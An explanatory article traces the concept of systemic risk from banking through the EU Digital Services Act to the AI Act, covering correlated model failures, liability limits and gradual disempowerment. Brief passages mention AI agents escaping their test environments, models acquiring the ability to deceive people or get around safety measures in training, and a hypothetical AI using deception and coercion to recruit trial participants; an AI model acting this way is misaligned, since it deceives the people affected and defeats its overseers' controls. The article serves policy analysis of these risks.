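# Systemic risk from general-purpose AI models, its fall from international agendas after 2024 and its return in 2026

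## What systemic risk means in finance, platform law and AI

Systemic risk is the danger that trouble in one part of a system will spread to the whole system. Economists developed the idea to explain banking crises. The European Union brought the term into technology law with the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms, and then with the AI Act of 2024. In the AI Act, it means large-scale risk from the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Examples include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon and a system that its operators can no longer stop. Governments discussed the same dangers, mostly under other names, at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Severe AI risk became less prominent in summit texts and public institutions in 2025 and early 2026. It regained prominence after the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems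 that carry out long tasks on their own) caused a series of incidents.

The word "systemic" changed meaning when it moved from finance to platform law, and again when it moved to AI, so a claim that systemic risk rose or fell on an agenda is of little use until we know which meaning is intended.

### The models, and how regulators measure them

Under the AI Act's definitions, set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The large language models behind chatbots qualify, but a program that only reads chest X-rays does not, even if it is highly accurate, because its range is too narrow.

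A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A model at the frontier in 2023 was still a general-purpose model in 2026, but it was no longer a frontier model because newer ones had long overtaken it. The AI summits used the term "frontier", while the AI Act refers to roughly the same models by their "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

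Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. A common rule of thumb for language models allows six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about

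6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros. Compute is an appealing measure largely because a developer can count it before anyone has tested the model, but it measures the effort put into training and is only an indirect indicator of harm.

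### Systemic risk in banking

Contagion through mutual debts occurs when one bank's failure spreads losses to its creditors and then to theirs. Suppose bank A owes bank B 10 million euros, and B has 8 million of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. If A fails and repays nothing, B is insolvent too. B's own creditors, who may never have dealt with A, then face losses.

Banks with a common exposure can lose money together even if they have never lent to each other. If a dozen banks hold the same kind of bond, they all lose when its price drops. If a few of them then sell in a hurry, the price drops further and the others lose again.

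Both mechanisms were at work in 2008. Banks and funds across the United States and Europe held securities that bundled American home loans, so falling house prices hurt them all at the same time. On 15 September the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. A large money-market fund, the Reserve Primary Fund, had lent to Lehman. On 16 September the fund's shares fell below their usual value of one dollar, and investors began to pull money out of similar funds that had no such losses. That day the US Federal Reserve also agreed to lend up to 85 billion dollars to the insurer AIG. AIG had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities, and if it had collapsed, all of those banks would have had to bear the losses themselves.

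The G20 governments then asked for guidance on how to spot the next institution of this kind. The answer, in the IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), came from staff at three organisations: the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks) and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. They defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services with two features: an impairment of all or part of the financial system causes it, and it could seriously damage the real economy. Three criteria help to find the dangerous institutions:

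- size, or the volume of services that an institution provides;
- substitutability, or how readily others could provide the same services if it failed;
- interconnectedness, or its links with the rest of the system.

A small institution can still matter. The staff mention groups of minor firms that fall into distress at the same time, and clearing houses, which settle trades between banks and which nobody can replace quickly. They also limit the definition in a way that will matter for AI. A collapse in share prices that makes households feel poorer may badly hurt the economy, but it is systemic only if it disrupts a financial service.

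The case for special rules rests on an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision. Each bank has reason to manage its own risk but little reason to consider what its failure would do to everyone else. Regulators therefore set stricter requirements for banks whose failure would spread. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) names 29 of them. They must hold extra capital, keep enough loss-absorbing debt, plan for their own orderly failure and meet higher expectations for risk management. The extra capital rises with a bank's systemic importance. S&P Global (2025) gives 1%, 1.5% and 2% for the lowest three of five steps, and reports that Deutsche Bank moved down a step that year while Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up one.

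The 2009 guidance warns that systemic importance shifts with the state of the economy and that drawing a sharp line between systemic and non-systemic firms takes considerable judgment. Still, a bank supervisor knows what the system is, what service it provides and how a failure would spread. Lawmakers who borrowed the term for platforms and AI knew much less about each of these.

### Four groups of risk in the Digital Services Act

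The Digital Services Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), contains no definition of systemic risk. Article 34 has a list instead. Very large online platforms and search engines must look for systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do so at least once a year, and again before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. "Very large" means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The list has four groups:

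- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The companies must then reduce the risks they find, and outside auditors check their work. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) counts nineteen services that published their first assessments and audits in late 2024.

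Platform law keeps little of the financial concept of systemic risk. It still considers size, measured by the number of users, but leaves out substitutability and the debts institutions owe each other. A bank threatens the system when it fails, whereas a platform can pose every risk on the list while its servers and recommendation software work as intended.

The legal scholar Palumbo (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "systemic" in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*. A risk might be systemic because it arises from a technological system, or because it threatens a social system, such as elections or the flow of news. He accepts both meanings but gives more weight to the second, since a risk that merely starts in a system would hardly need its own legal category. Banking supervisors at least have balance sheets and a record of past crises,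 but Palumbo complains that nobody has a worked-out theory of how posts on a platform, or the outputs of an AI model, bring down a social system.

### Three senses now in use for AI

Writers on AI inherited the term "systemic risk" and use it in three senses. The financial sense is the original, and economists and some critics of the AI Act still use it. The EU sense comes from Article 3(65) of the AI Act. The report sense comes from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit.

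| Sense | What makes a risk systemic |
|---|---|
| EU | It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has significant effects on the EU market or society, and can spread at scale through the products that others build on a model |
| Report | It comes from the wide use of AI across society, as with effects on labour markets; misuse and malfunction are separate categories |
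| Financial | One failure spreads through links between institutions until the whole system stops working |

A criminal group could use a frontier model to find an unknown flaw in software that thousands of organisations run, and to write the code to exploit it. The group could then lock the computers of several hospitals and a payments company.

This is very probably a systemic risk in the EU sense. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, note that cyber offence is one of four specified systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice, the guidance for companies that provide general-purpose models. But on the reading of the law that they think prevails, the advanced model must make the danger significantly greater than older models would. If a model from three years earlier would have served the criminals just as well, the risk would not count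 as systemic, however badly the hospitals were harmed.

Under the report's definition, the same attack is misuse rather than systemic risk because somebody used the tool with the intent to do harm. The number of hospitals locked does not change that classification.

In the financial sense, whether the event is systemic depends on its consequences. If the payments company restores its backups by the evening and its customers use a competitor in the meantime, the event is not systemic. If banks could settle with each other only through that company, and solvent banks begin to miss payments as a result, it is systemic in the full 2008 sense. Under the 2009 guidance, it does not matter that the shock came from outside the financial system.

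The answers for a slow loss of office jobs to AI are nearly the opposite of those for the attack. Such a loss is a standard systemic risk in the report sense. It fails the financial test unless it stops a financial service, for the same reason that a fall in household wealth does. It is doubtful whether it qualifies in the EU sense, because the legal definition extends to effects on "society as a whole" but the Code's four specified risks do not include job losses.

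Hacker and colleagues regard the EU sense as at least partly mistaken. Finance researchers look for systemic risk in the interactions between parts of a system, whereas the AI Act bases it on the capabilities of a single part. In Hacker and colleagues' view, a modest model used in hundreds of hiring and lending systems may be more systemic than a more capable one that few people use. Several models with similar training data could also fail in the same way at the same time, which is a form of common exposure. Hacker and colleagues are surely right about the history of the word. But the AI Act may still regulate the right models, since a very capable model could do society-wide harm through one user, without a chain of failing institutions. The dispute is partly over whether "systemic" is a good name for that kind of risk.

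### How wide the term had become by the end of 2024

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature to catalogue the range of AI risks that academics had described as systemic. It appeared in the months after the AI Act became law, and the team meant it to help the EU bodies then writing guidance for AI companies. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

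The team searched three academic databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts and settled their disagreements by discussion. That left 112 documents for a closer check, and 86 passed it. From these the team drew 13 categories of risk:

- control (AI systems that act against human interests), security, and warfare;
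- democracy, information, fundamental rights, and discrimination;
- the economy, the concentration of power, and failures of governance;
- the environment, harms to non-humans (including any future AI that can suffer), and irreversible change to society.

They also listed 50 sources of risk, the conditions that lead to the harms. Some are properties of models, such as the ability to persuade people or to enhance pathogens. Others have more to do with business and politics, including advertising-driven business models, dependence on a few providers, and races between developers. Bank supervisors would recognise algorithmic monoculture, in which so many organisations rely on the same models that one flaw affects them all.

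The taxonomy is broad partly because of how the team searched. Besides "systemic risk", the team searched for "existential risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact", among other phrases, so the 13 categories cover the whole literature on large-scale harm from AI, not only work that uses the word "systemic". The team also drew on Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the AI Act that already ranges from major accidents to disinformation. The last item in that passage is an event that sets off a "chain reaction" across a city or a sector, which is the idea of systemic risk used in banking. Many of the documents were not peer reviewed, the team read them rapidly for this first version, and it did not assess whether any of the risks was plausible. A risk's inclusion in the taxonomy therefore shows only that at least one academic had raised it in writing.

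Uuk and colleagues concluded that systemic risks from AI are usually cumulative and seldom have a single source, and compared them to climate change. The collapse of Lehman Brothers was almost the opposite, a sudden failure at a single firm. The review's conclusion also fits badly with the Code of Practice. Hacker and colleagues summarise the Code's four specified risks as loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Within eight months of the review, the working list in Brussels had shrunk from 13 broad categories to these four much narrower risks, at least three of which could arrive suddenly.

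### Frontier risk, the usual subject of summit texts

Most summit texts are about frontier risk and seldom use the word "systemic". Frontier risk is severe risk from the most capable models, chiefly dangerous misuse and loss of control. It overlaps heavily with the EU's sense of systemic risk, as the Code's list shows, but hardly at all with the report's sense, which excludes misuse and malfunction. The cyberattack on the hospitals is therefore a frontier risk, while the slow loss of office jobs is not.

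A search for the words "systemic risk" in summit declarations would therefore miss most of this history. The rise, fall and return between 2023 and 2026 was mainly in governments' attention to frontier risk, whatever they called it. Attention to jobs, inequality or the power of a few companies could move the other way in the same document. For example, a text might drop loss of control, one kind of "systemic" risk, and add a page on employment, another kind.

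### Main events, 2023 to 2026

The date of the Code of Practice comes from DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

- November 2023: Governments hold the first AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the United Kingdom and the United States announce AI safety institutes.
- January 2024: The European Commission creates the AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models.
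- May 2024: At the Seoul summit, leading AI companies sign commitments on frontier safety.
- June 2024: The EU adopts the AI Act, which enters into force in August.
- December 2024: Uuk and colleagues release their taxonomy of systemic risks.
- January 2025: The first full International AI Safety Report appears.
- February 2025: The Paris summit takes place, and days later the United Kingdom renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
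- June 2025: The United States renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- 10 July 2025: The Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
- August 2025: The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- February 2026: The second International AI Safety Report appears, and India hosts the New Delhi summit.
- July 2026: The EU amends the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus.
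- Summer 2026: AI agents cause a series of incidents, and frontier risk begins its return to diplomacy.

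## The arguments for separating systemic risk from harm to individuals

The law already has remedies for many of the harms AI does to individuals. A job applicant can bring a discrimination claim if a screening program rejects her because of her race, and a patient can sue the manufacturer if a faulty medical device injures him. Anyone who wants a separate category for systemic risk has to explain what these remedies miss. Lawyers, economists and computer scientists have offered five main arguments, which often appear together but rest on different premises. Some support rules on AI models, while others support only rules on how people use AI or how the AI market works.

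### Harms without a complainant

European law leaves much of its enforcement to individuals, who must show that someone breached their rights or harmed them personally. Some harms give no individual a claim worth bringing. Nobody will stop those harms if enforcement depends on a complaint, so a public authority needs the power to act without one.

The legal scholar Smuha (2021) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Beyond the individual*. She distinguishes three kinds of harm, using the example of a facial recognition system biased against people of colour. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person whom the system treats unfairly. Collective harm is the sum of these individual harms across the group. Societal harm is a setback to an interest the whole society holds. Even people the system never scans have an interest in living in a country that treats its citizens equally.

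Smuha gives three reasons why individual lawsuits protect that last interest badly. The knowledge gap problem is that people rarely find out that an opaque system has wronged them, let alone prove it. The threshold problem is that the harm to each person may be too small to justify a case. If a pricing algorithm overcharges a million people by 5 euros each, the total is 5 million euros, but nobody will pay a lawyer 2,000 euros to recover 5. The egocentrism problem is that people can sign away a protection that others also rely on. A user may accept an app's terms because she likes the app, and a political campaign may then use her data to manipulate voters who never accepted those terms.

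A critic could answer that this is a defect of court procedure, not a new kind of risk. Group lawsuits would resolve the overcharged customers' claims, and regulators could look for hidden bias under existing discrimination law. Smuha's own remedies, which she takes from environmental law, are also largely procedural. They are impact assessments open to public comment, an independent agency that monitors the effects, and rights to obtain information and go to court without proof of personal harm.

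Group lawsuits work only if there are individual claims to group. If targeted messages swing an election, voters who never saw one also live under the result, but they have no individual claims to bring. That seems enough to justify public enforcement, but not special rules for general-purpose models, because Smuha's three examples (facial recognition, voter manipulation and automated help for public officials) all concern particular uses of AI.

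### A thousand hospitals and one model

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system to decide which emergency patients to see first, and that each system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 10 systems fail in an average year, and in most years the number is between 4 and 16. Now suppose that all 1,000 systems run on one model, which has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and that they all fail if it does. The expected number of failures is still 10 a year and each hospital's risk is still 1%, but there is now a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 systems fail together.

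| In one year | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 99 |
| Chance that no hospital fails | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that 100 or more fail | less than 1 in 10^64 | 1% |

Ten failures are manageable because ambulances can drive to another hospital, but if all 1,000 hospitals fail, ambulances have nowhere to take patients. As a rough illustration, suppose that harm rises with the square of the number of hospitals that fail. The average of that square is about 110 with independent failures and 10,000 with the shared model, so expected harm is about 90 times greater with the shared model.

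The argument is that failures do more harm when they happen together than when the same number are spread out, and that a shared model makes them happen together. An inspector who checks hospitals one at a time will not notice whether their failures coincide, so somebody has to look at all the hospitals at once.

Real dependence usually lies somewhere between the two columns. If ρ is the correlation between any two hospitals' failures, the standard deviation of the total is

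√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]),

where n is the number of hospitals and p is each one's chance of failure. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 3 hospitals to about 32. Investors call the part of a risk that averages out across many holdings "idiosyncratic", and the shared part that remains "systematic". *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this distinction to fleets of AI agents, and concludes that backups and monitoring can control the first part while only structural prevention reduces the second. Its numbers are illustrative, like the ones above.

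Something like this happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers, which then crashed. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data, or 34%. They identified 239 of the disrupted services as directly related to patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. The software was not a general-purpose AI model, and the team measured unreachable services, not injured patients, but the loss of systems at several hundred hospitals on the same morning points to a common cause.

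One objection is that hospitals don't all use one model, and that competition between suppliers should keep their failures independent. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) gives this some support. It tested whether systems built on the same foundation model (a model that others adapt to their own tasks) tend to fail the same people. Unexpectedly, sharing a model did not always make outcomes more uniform, and much depended on how developers adapted it.

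Later work on language models is less reassuring. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The paper also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If the firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

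*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure for legal questions, where models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the answers right, less than the 90.5% that the best model got alone.

A hospital that switches to a rival's model escapes the first supplier's outages, but the new model may make the same errors of judgement. A shared model can also do harm without malfunctioning. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a group of decision-makers can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for any one of them alone.

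### One developer and thousands of deployers

A hospital that uses a general-purpose model over the internet cannot retrain it or easily find out how many other hospitals, or how many of its own suppliers, use the same one. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes the same situation in British finance, where individual firms cannot see a shared dependency or remove it with their own controls. The developer can examine the model and change it for everybody. If one company can prevent a harm far more cheaply than thousands of others, it makes sense to give that company the duty to prevent it.

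Some dangers also arise before anyone deploys a model. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a system for evaluating job candidates, which is risky because of how it is used, with the underlying model, which may acquire the ability to deceive people or get around safety measures during training. A rule that applied only to the recruiter using the system would come too late to address the risk that arises in training.

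The CrowdStrike outage complicates this argument, because the company could break millions of computers with one update, but the repair required manual access to each machine. AI models can be similarly hard to fix. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), it cannot recall the copies users have downloaded. Kierans and colleagues add that a dangerous ability may be impossible to remove without full retraining.

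Successfully fixing a defect in a model can also cause trouble, because everyone who uses the model receives the fix at about the same time. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that all the insurers that adopt the corrected model benefit. But a change to the model could also prompt several insurers to revise their reserves or coverage at once.

These are mostly objections to relying on repairs after release. They strengthen the case for testing before release, when the developer controls every copy and no hospital depends on the model yet. They also show why the developer's duty cannot replace the hospital's. The developer does not know which patients would be in danger during an outage, and it cannot train the nurses to manage without the system.

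### Damage larger than a company can pay for

Companies take care partly because they expect to pay for the damage they cause. But a company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance will cover, so damage beyond that amount costs it nothing. If its product could do damage on that scale, the threat of a lawsuit will not make it careful enough, and the state needs some way to intervene beforehand. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this idea, from the economist Steven Shavell, to young companies that sell AI legal advice and have little money.

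Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and insurance, and its model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A safety measure that costs $1 billion would halve that chance. The measure is worth 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion, to society, so the developer ought to adopt it. But the developer can lose only $20 billion, so the measure reduces its expected payments by 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million. If it cares only about money, it won't adopt the measure.

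In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that this is the AI industry's main problem. He puts the upper limit of commercial cover at about $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay a claim of that size, since they each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, but many start-ups probably could not. In mid-2025 it was uncertain whether OpenAI and Anthropic could. Both have grown several times over since then, which strengthens his objection.

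However, Trout chose 20 billion because insurers could cover it, and he avoided estimating what a catastrophe would cost. A pandemic from an engineered pathogen could cost more than any of these companies is worth, so his objection holds for large accidents but not for the very largest.

Another response is to reform liability law. Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that courts award extra damages after near misses, accidents that could easily have been far worse. Developers would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while they were still solvent. In his example, an AI system uses deception and coercion to recruit 100 people for a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the jury also finds that the deployment carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $2 billion, and each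 plaintiff would receive a further $20 million.

Weil acknowledges the scheme's difficulties. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they dislike awards many times larger than the actual harm. The scheme also fails if catastrophes are likely to happen without smaller accidents first. Finally, someone has to estimate the 0.2%. If the true figure were 0.02%, the correct award would be 200 million dollars instead of 2 billion.

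Weil replies that regulators need an estimate too, and have to make it before there is any evidence from an accident. This is a fair point, but an error in the estimate affects a jury's award more than a regulator's decision. A regulator may be right to demand a safety test whether the chance is 0.2% or 0.02%, while the jury's award would change tenfold.

Compulsory insurance is a possible compromise, and both men favour some form of it. Trout would prefer a specialised insurer that covers only catastrophic risks, ideally one that the AI developers own jointly. But shared models are a problem for insurers as well. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) relays a warning from Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, that insurers may be able to absorb one client's large loss but cannot easily price the losses that many clients would suffer together if an AI provider failed.

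Nuclear power is a precedent for capping liability. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability to the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues observe that such a cap does not limit the harm itself. Weil rejects this approach for AI because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, while nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe.

### Harm across borders and harm that nobody can undo

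Compensation works only if a court can reach the company responsible and money can roughly make up for what the victims lost. Both conditions may fail. A developer in one country can cause harm in fifty others, and no payment will remove a new pathogen from circulation. Governments then have a reason to work together to prevent the harm.

Environmental law developed partly in response to the same problem. Smuha describes how pollution from one city harms people in other countries and future generations, and notes that the cross-border effects of pollution increased the need for common European rules. For AI, Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce each other's liability judgments, though he concedes that it may not be feasible.

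Online fraud also crosses borders, and any death is irreversible for the person who dies, so neither feature is unique to systemic risk. A better test of irreversibility is whether anyone can still correct the mistake. Aviation became safe partly because engineers studied fatal crashes and improved later aircraft. After losing control of a powerful AI system, people might be unable to make such corrections.

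The point about borders is weaker. It is a good reason for governments to cooperate, but it applies equally to rules on models, rules on uses and ordinary police work.

### Slow harm and the focus on sudden catastrophe

Most of the examples so far have been sudden events. A body of research on structural and accumulative risk treats this focus as a serious limitation, because AI could do great harm to a society without any single disaster.

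Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that the usual division between misuse and accidents directs attention to the last step before a harm, either the person who misused a system or the system that malfunctioned. They add a third category, structure, for the ways a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. If AI helped one country find its rival's hidden nuclear missiles, the rival would have more reason to fire early in a crisis, for fear of losing them. This could happen without anyone misusing an AI system or any system malfunctioning, and a safety test on the model would probably find nothing wrong.

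*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions such as manipulation, insecurity and economic instability interact over years and weaken a society's ability to recover. Eventually the society collapses from an event it could once have survived.

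*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose the ability to steer their institutions without a collapse or any AI system seizing control. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need their taxes and labour, and companies need people as workers and customers. As AI takes over the work, this dependence weakens. Any single company or state that holds back risks falling behind its competitors, and those who gain economic power can use it to shape politics and culture in their favour.

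These arguments describe mechanisms that have had little direct measurement so far, though their early stages are familiar. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, describes how lawful systems for recommending and ranking products gradually change people's behaviour and favour some sellers over others. It says EU rules mostly miss such effects because they focus on illegal content, identifiable incidents and clear causes. Smuha adds that responsibility is hard to assign when harm comes from the combined conduct of many organisations that each contribute a little.

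The challenge succeeds against any definition of systemic risk that includes only disasters. It is a weaker argument for giving disasters less attention, because slow and sudden harms can make each other worse. Suppose the 1,000 hospitals save money by laying off the nurses who can prioritise patients without the AI system. The model's chance of failure stays at 1%, but the same failure would kill more people with each passing year.

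### Four objections to the category

Lawyers object that "systemic risk" is too vague, since a company cannot obey a duty to control it without knowing what counts. Kierans and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not yet defined a working method to identify high-impact capabilities. Yet courts have long enforced standards as loose as "reasonable care". Kierans and colleagues recall a 1932 American case in which the court faulted a tugboat operator for lacking a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo.

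Regulators can also replace a vague idea with something they can count, such as training compute. Smuha suggests breaking abstract interests into parts that can be measured, as existing indices do for the rule of law. Vagueness is still a bigger problem for slow societal harms than for catastrophic misuse, because a laboratory can test whether a model helps people to make a pathogen, but there is no comparable test for whether it weakens democracy.

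Other critics object that the category pushes other harms aside. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies briefed the UN Security Council on extreme risks. A former OECD chief of staff argues in an IPS Journal essay that the briefing left out AI's effects on jobs and society, which already affect people and can be as serious as a loss of control. The essay mentions algorithmic discrimination, unequal access to technology, young people's mental health and online violence against women. It also argues that talk of fixing the technology distracts from the political and economic structures behind many of the problems, including the concentration of wealth in a few companies.

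The premise that political attention is limited is surely correct. Whether extreme risks take attention away from discrimination is harder to establish. The essay describes one meeting of the Council, whose mandate is peace and security and which might not have discussed hiring algorithms in any case. The essay also supports rules for frontier models, including independent evaluations and an international oversight agency, provided the evaluations also cover AI's impact on people.

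The contrast between present harms and systemic risk also depends partly on how systemic risk is defined. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere because the firms' models selected similar applicants. If those rejected came mainly from one ethnic group, the result would be both discrimination and a failure of the whole system. The critics are right that a legislature that defines systemic risk as catastrophe alone will miss cases like this.

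There is also the philosophical objection that only people can suffer, so every societal harm must consist of harms to individuals, and a line between the two is artificial. Smuha answers that society has interests of its own, but this will not persuade anyone who thinks that only individuals have interests.

The hospital example gives a better answer. Each hospital has the same chance of failure in both versions, so the expected number of failures is also the same. Adding up the individual chances would not distinguish an ordinary year from a national emergency. A separate category can therefore rest on whether harms occur together, without treating society as a separate victim. Correlation comes in degrees, so the line will be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the line between a large bank and a systemically important one.

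The final objection is that the category favours speculation. Officials who investigate a faulty benefits algorithm have case files, but those who worry about loss of control have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate how often they occur. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, accept this but deny that governments should wait. Writing after AI agents from several companies had escaped their test environments, they argue that conclusive data may arrive too late to prevent harm. They recommend reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the ability to adapt as knowledge improves, none of which depends on a precise forecast.

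This is good advice when the measure is cheap or would be useful anyway, like a hospital's paper backup. It helps less when the measure would sacrifice a lot to guard against one particular scenario, as a ban on training larger models would, because nobody can judge whether the sacrifice is justified without some idea of how likely that scenario is.

### Rules on models, on uses and on markets

The most direct argument for rules on models, especially before release, is that the developer can act once. The arguments that some damage is too large to pay for or can't be reversed support such rules when the danger comes from what the model can do, such as helping someone make a pathogen. On their own, these two arguments justify prevention in general and would apply equally to a chemical plant. Combined with the developer's position, they explain why the duty should fall on a handful of AI companies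 as well as on their customers.

Harms that no one files a complaint about mainly justify rules on how AI is used and a public authority to enforce them. A ban on manipulative political targeting protects voters whichever model the campaign uses. The accumulative risks also justify such rules, as well as competition policy and taxation. Kommerskollegium wants stronger enforcement of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, with no new law. Testing individual models helps little here, because the harm depends on how millions of people and companies use the models.

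Shared dependence on a few providers is chiefly a reason to regulate market structure. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold 80% of the market for foundation models, so one flaw could spread quickly to many products. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, which reduces this risk somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of single points of failure across health care, finance and education.

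Rules could require hospitals and banks to keep a fallback, and suppliers to disclose which model their product uses. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* explains that disclosure matters because a customer who buys from two vendors gains no protection from a model's faults if both vendors use that model. Financial regulators already have some of the necessary powers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which treats technology suppliers to finance as critical infrastructure, and a similar British regime for "critical third parties". It forecast that Britain would designate major AI providers under that regime by the end of 2026.

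The arguments would also lead a legislature to supervise different models. A legislature concerned about catastrophic misuse and loss of control would supervise the most capable models, even if few people use them yet, while one concerned about shared dependence would supervise the most widely used models, including the modest hiring and lending models that concern Hacker and colleagues.

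## Which models the EU AI Act counts as carrying systemic risk

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for risky uses of AI and for powerful AI models. It classifies AI systems as "high-risk" by their use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants and deciding which emergency patients to see first, so a hospital's triage system would be high-risk however small its model. Whether a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" depends mainly on what it can do rather than how it is used. If the triage system runs on a frontier model, its supplier must meet the rules for high-risk systems, and the model's developer must meet the rules on systemic risk.

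### The definition in Article 3(65)

Under Article 3(65), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* page, a risk must meet three conditions to be systemic. It must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from a model's developer to the companies that sell products built on it.

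The word "specific" causes the most trouble. Hacker and colleagues describe three ways to read it:

- If it refers to a whole category of risk, such as cyberattacks, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can help with cyberattacks too.
- If it refers to the level of risk, cyberattacks qualify when the most advanced models make them significantly more likely or more harmful than older models do.
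- If a capability only has to be present in the most advanced models, and older ones may share it, then large-scale discrimination and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) could qualify as well.

They would prefer the permissive third reading but think the second prevails. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which can rise by degrees. Recital 110 also describes systemic risk as increasing with a model's capabilities. Suppose an attack would cost €1 billion, and help from an older model gives it a 1% chance of success while help from the newest gives it 3%. The expected loss rises from €10 million to €30 million, and that increase could make the risk systemic.

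The phrase "impact on the Union market" could exclude harms that cost nobody much money. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading, in which the EU market includes the rights that the law protects within it. The definition supports this reading because it says that an impact on the market can arise through effects on fundamental rights and public health. Those words would add little if the phrase were read in purely commercial terms.

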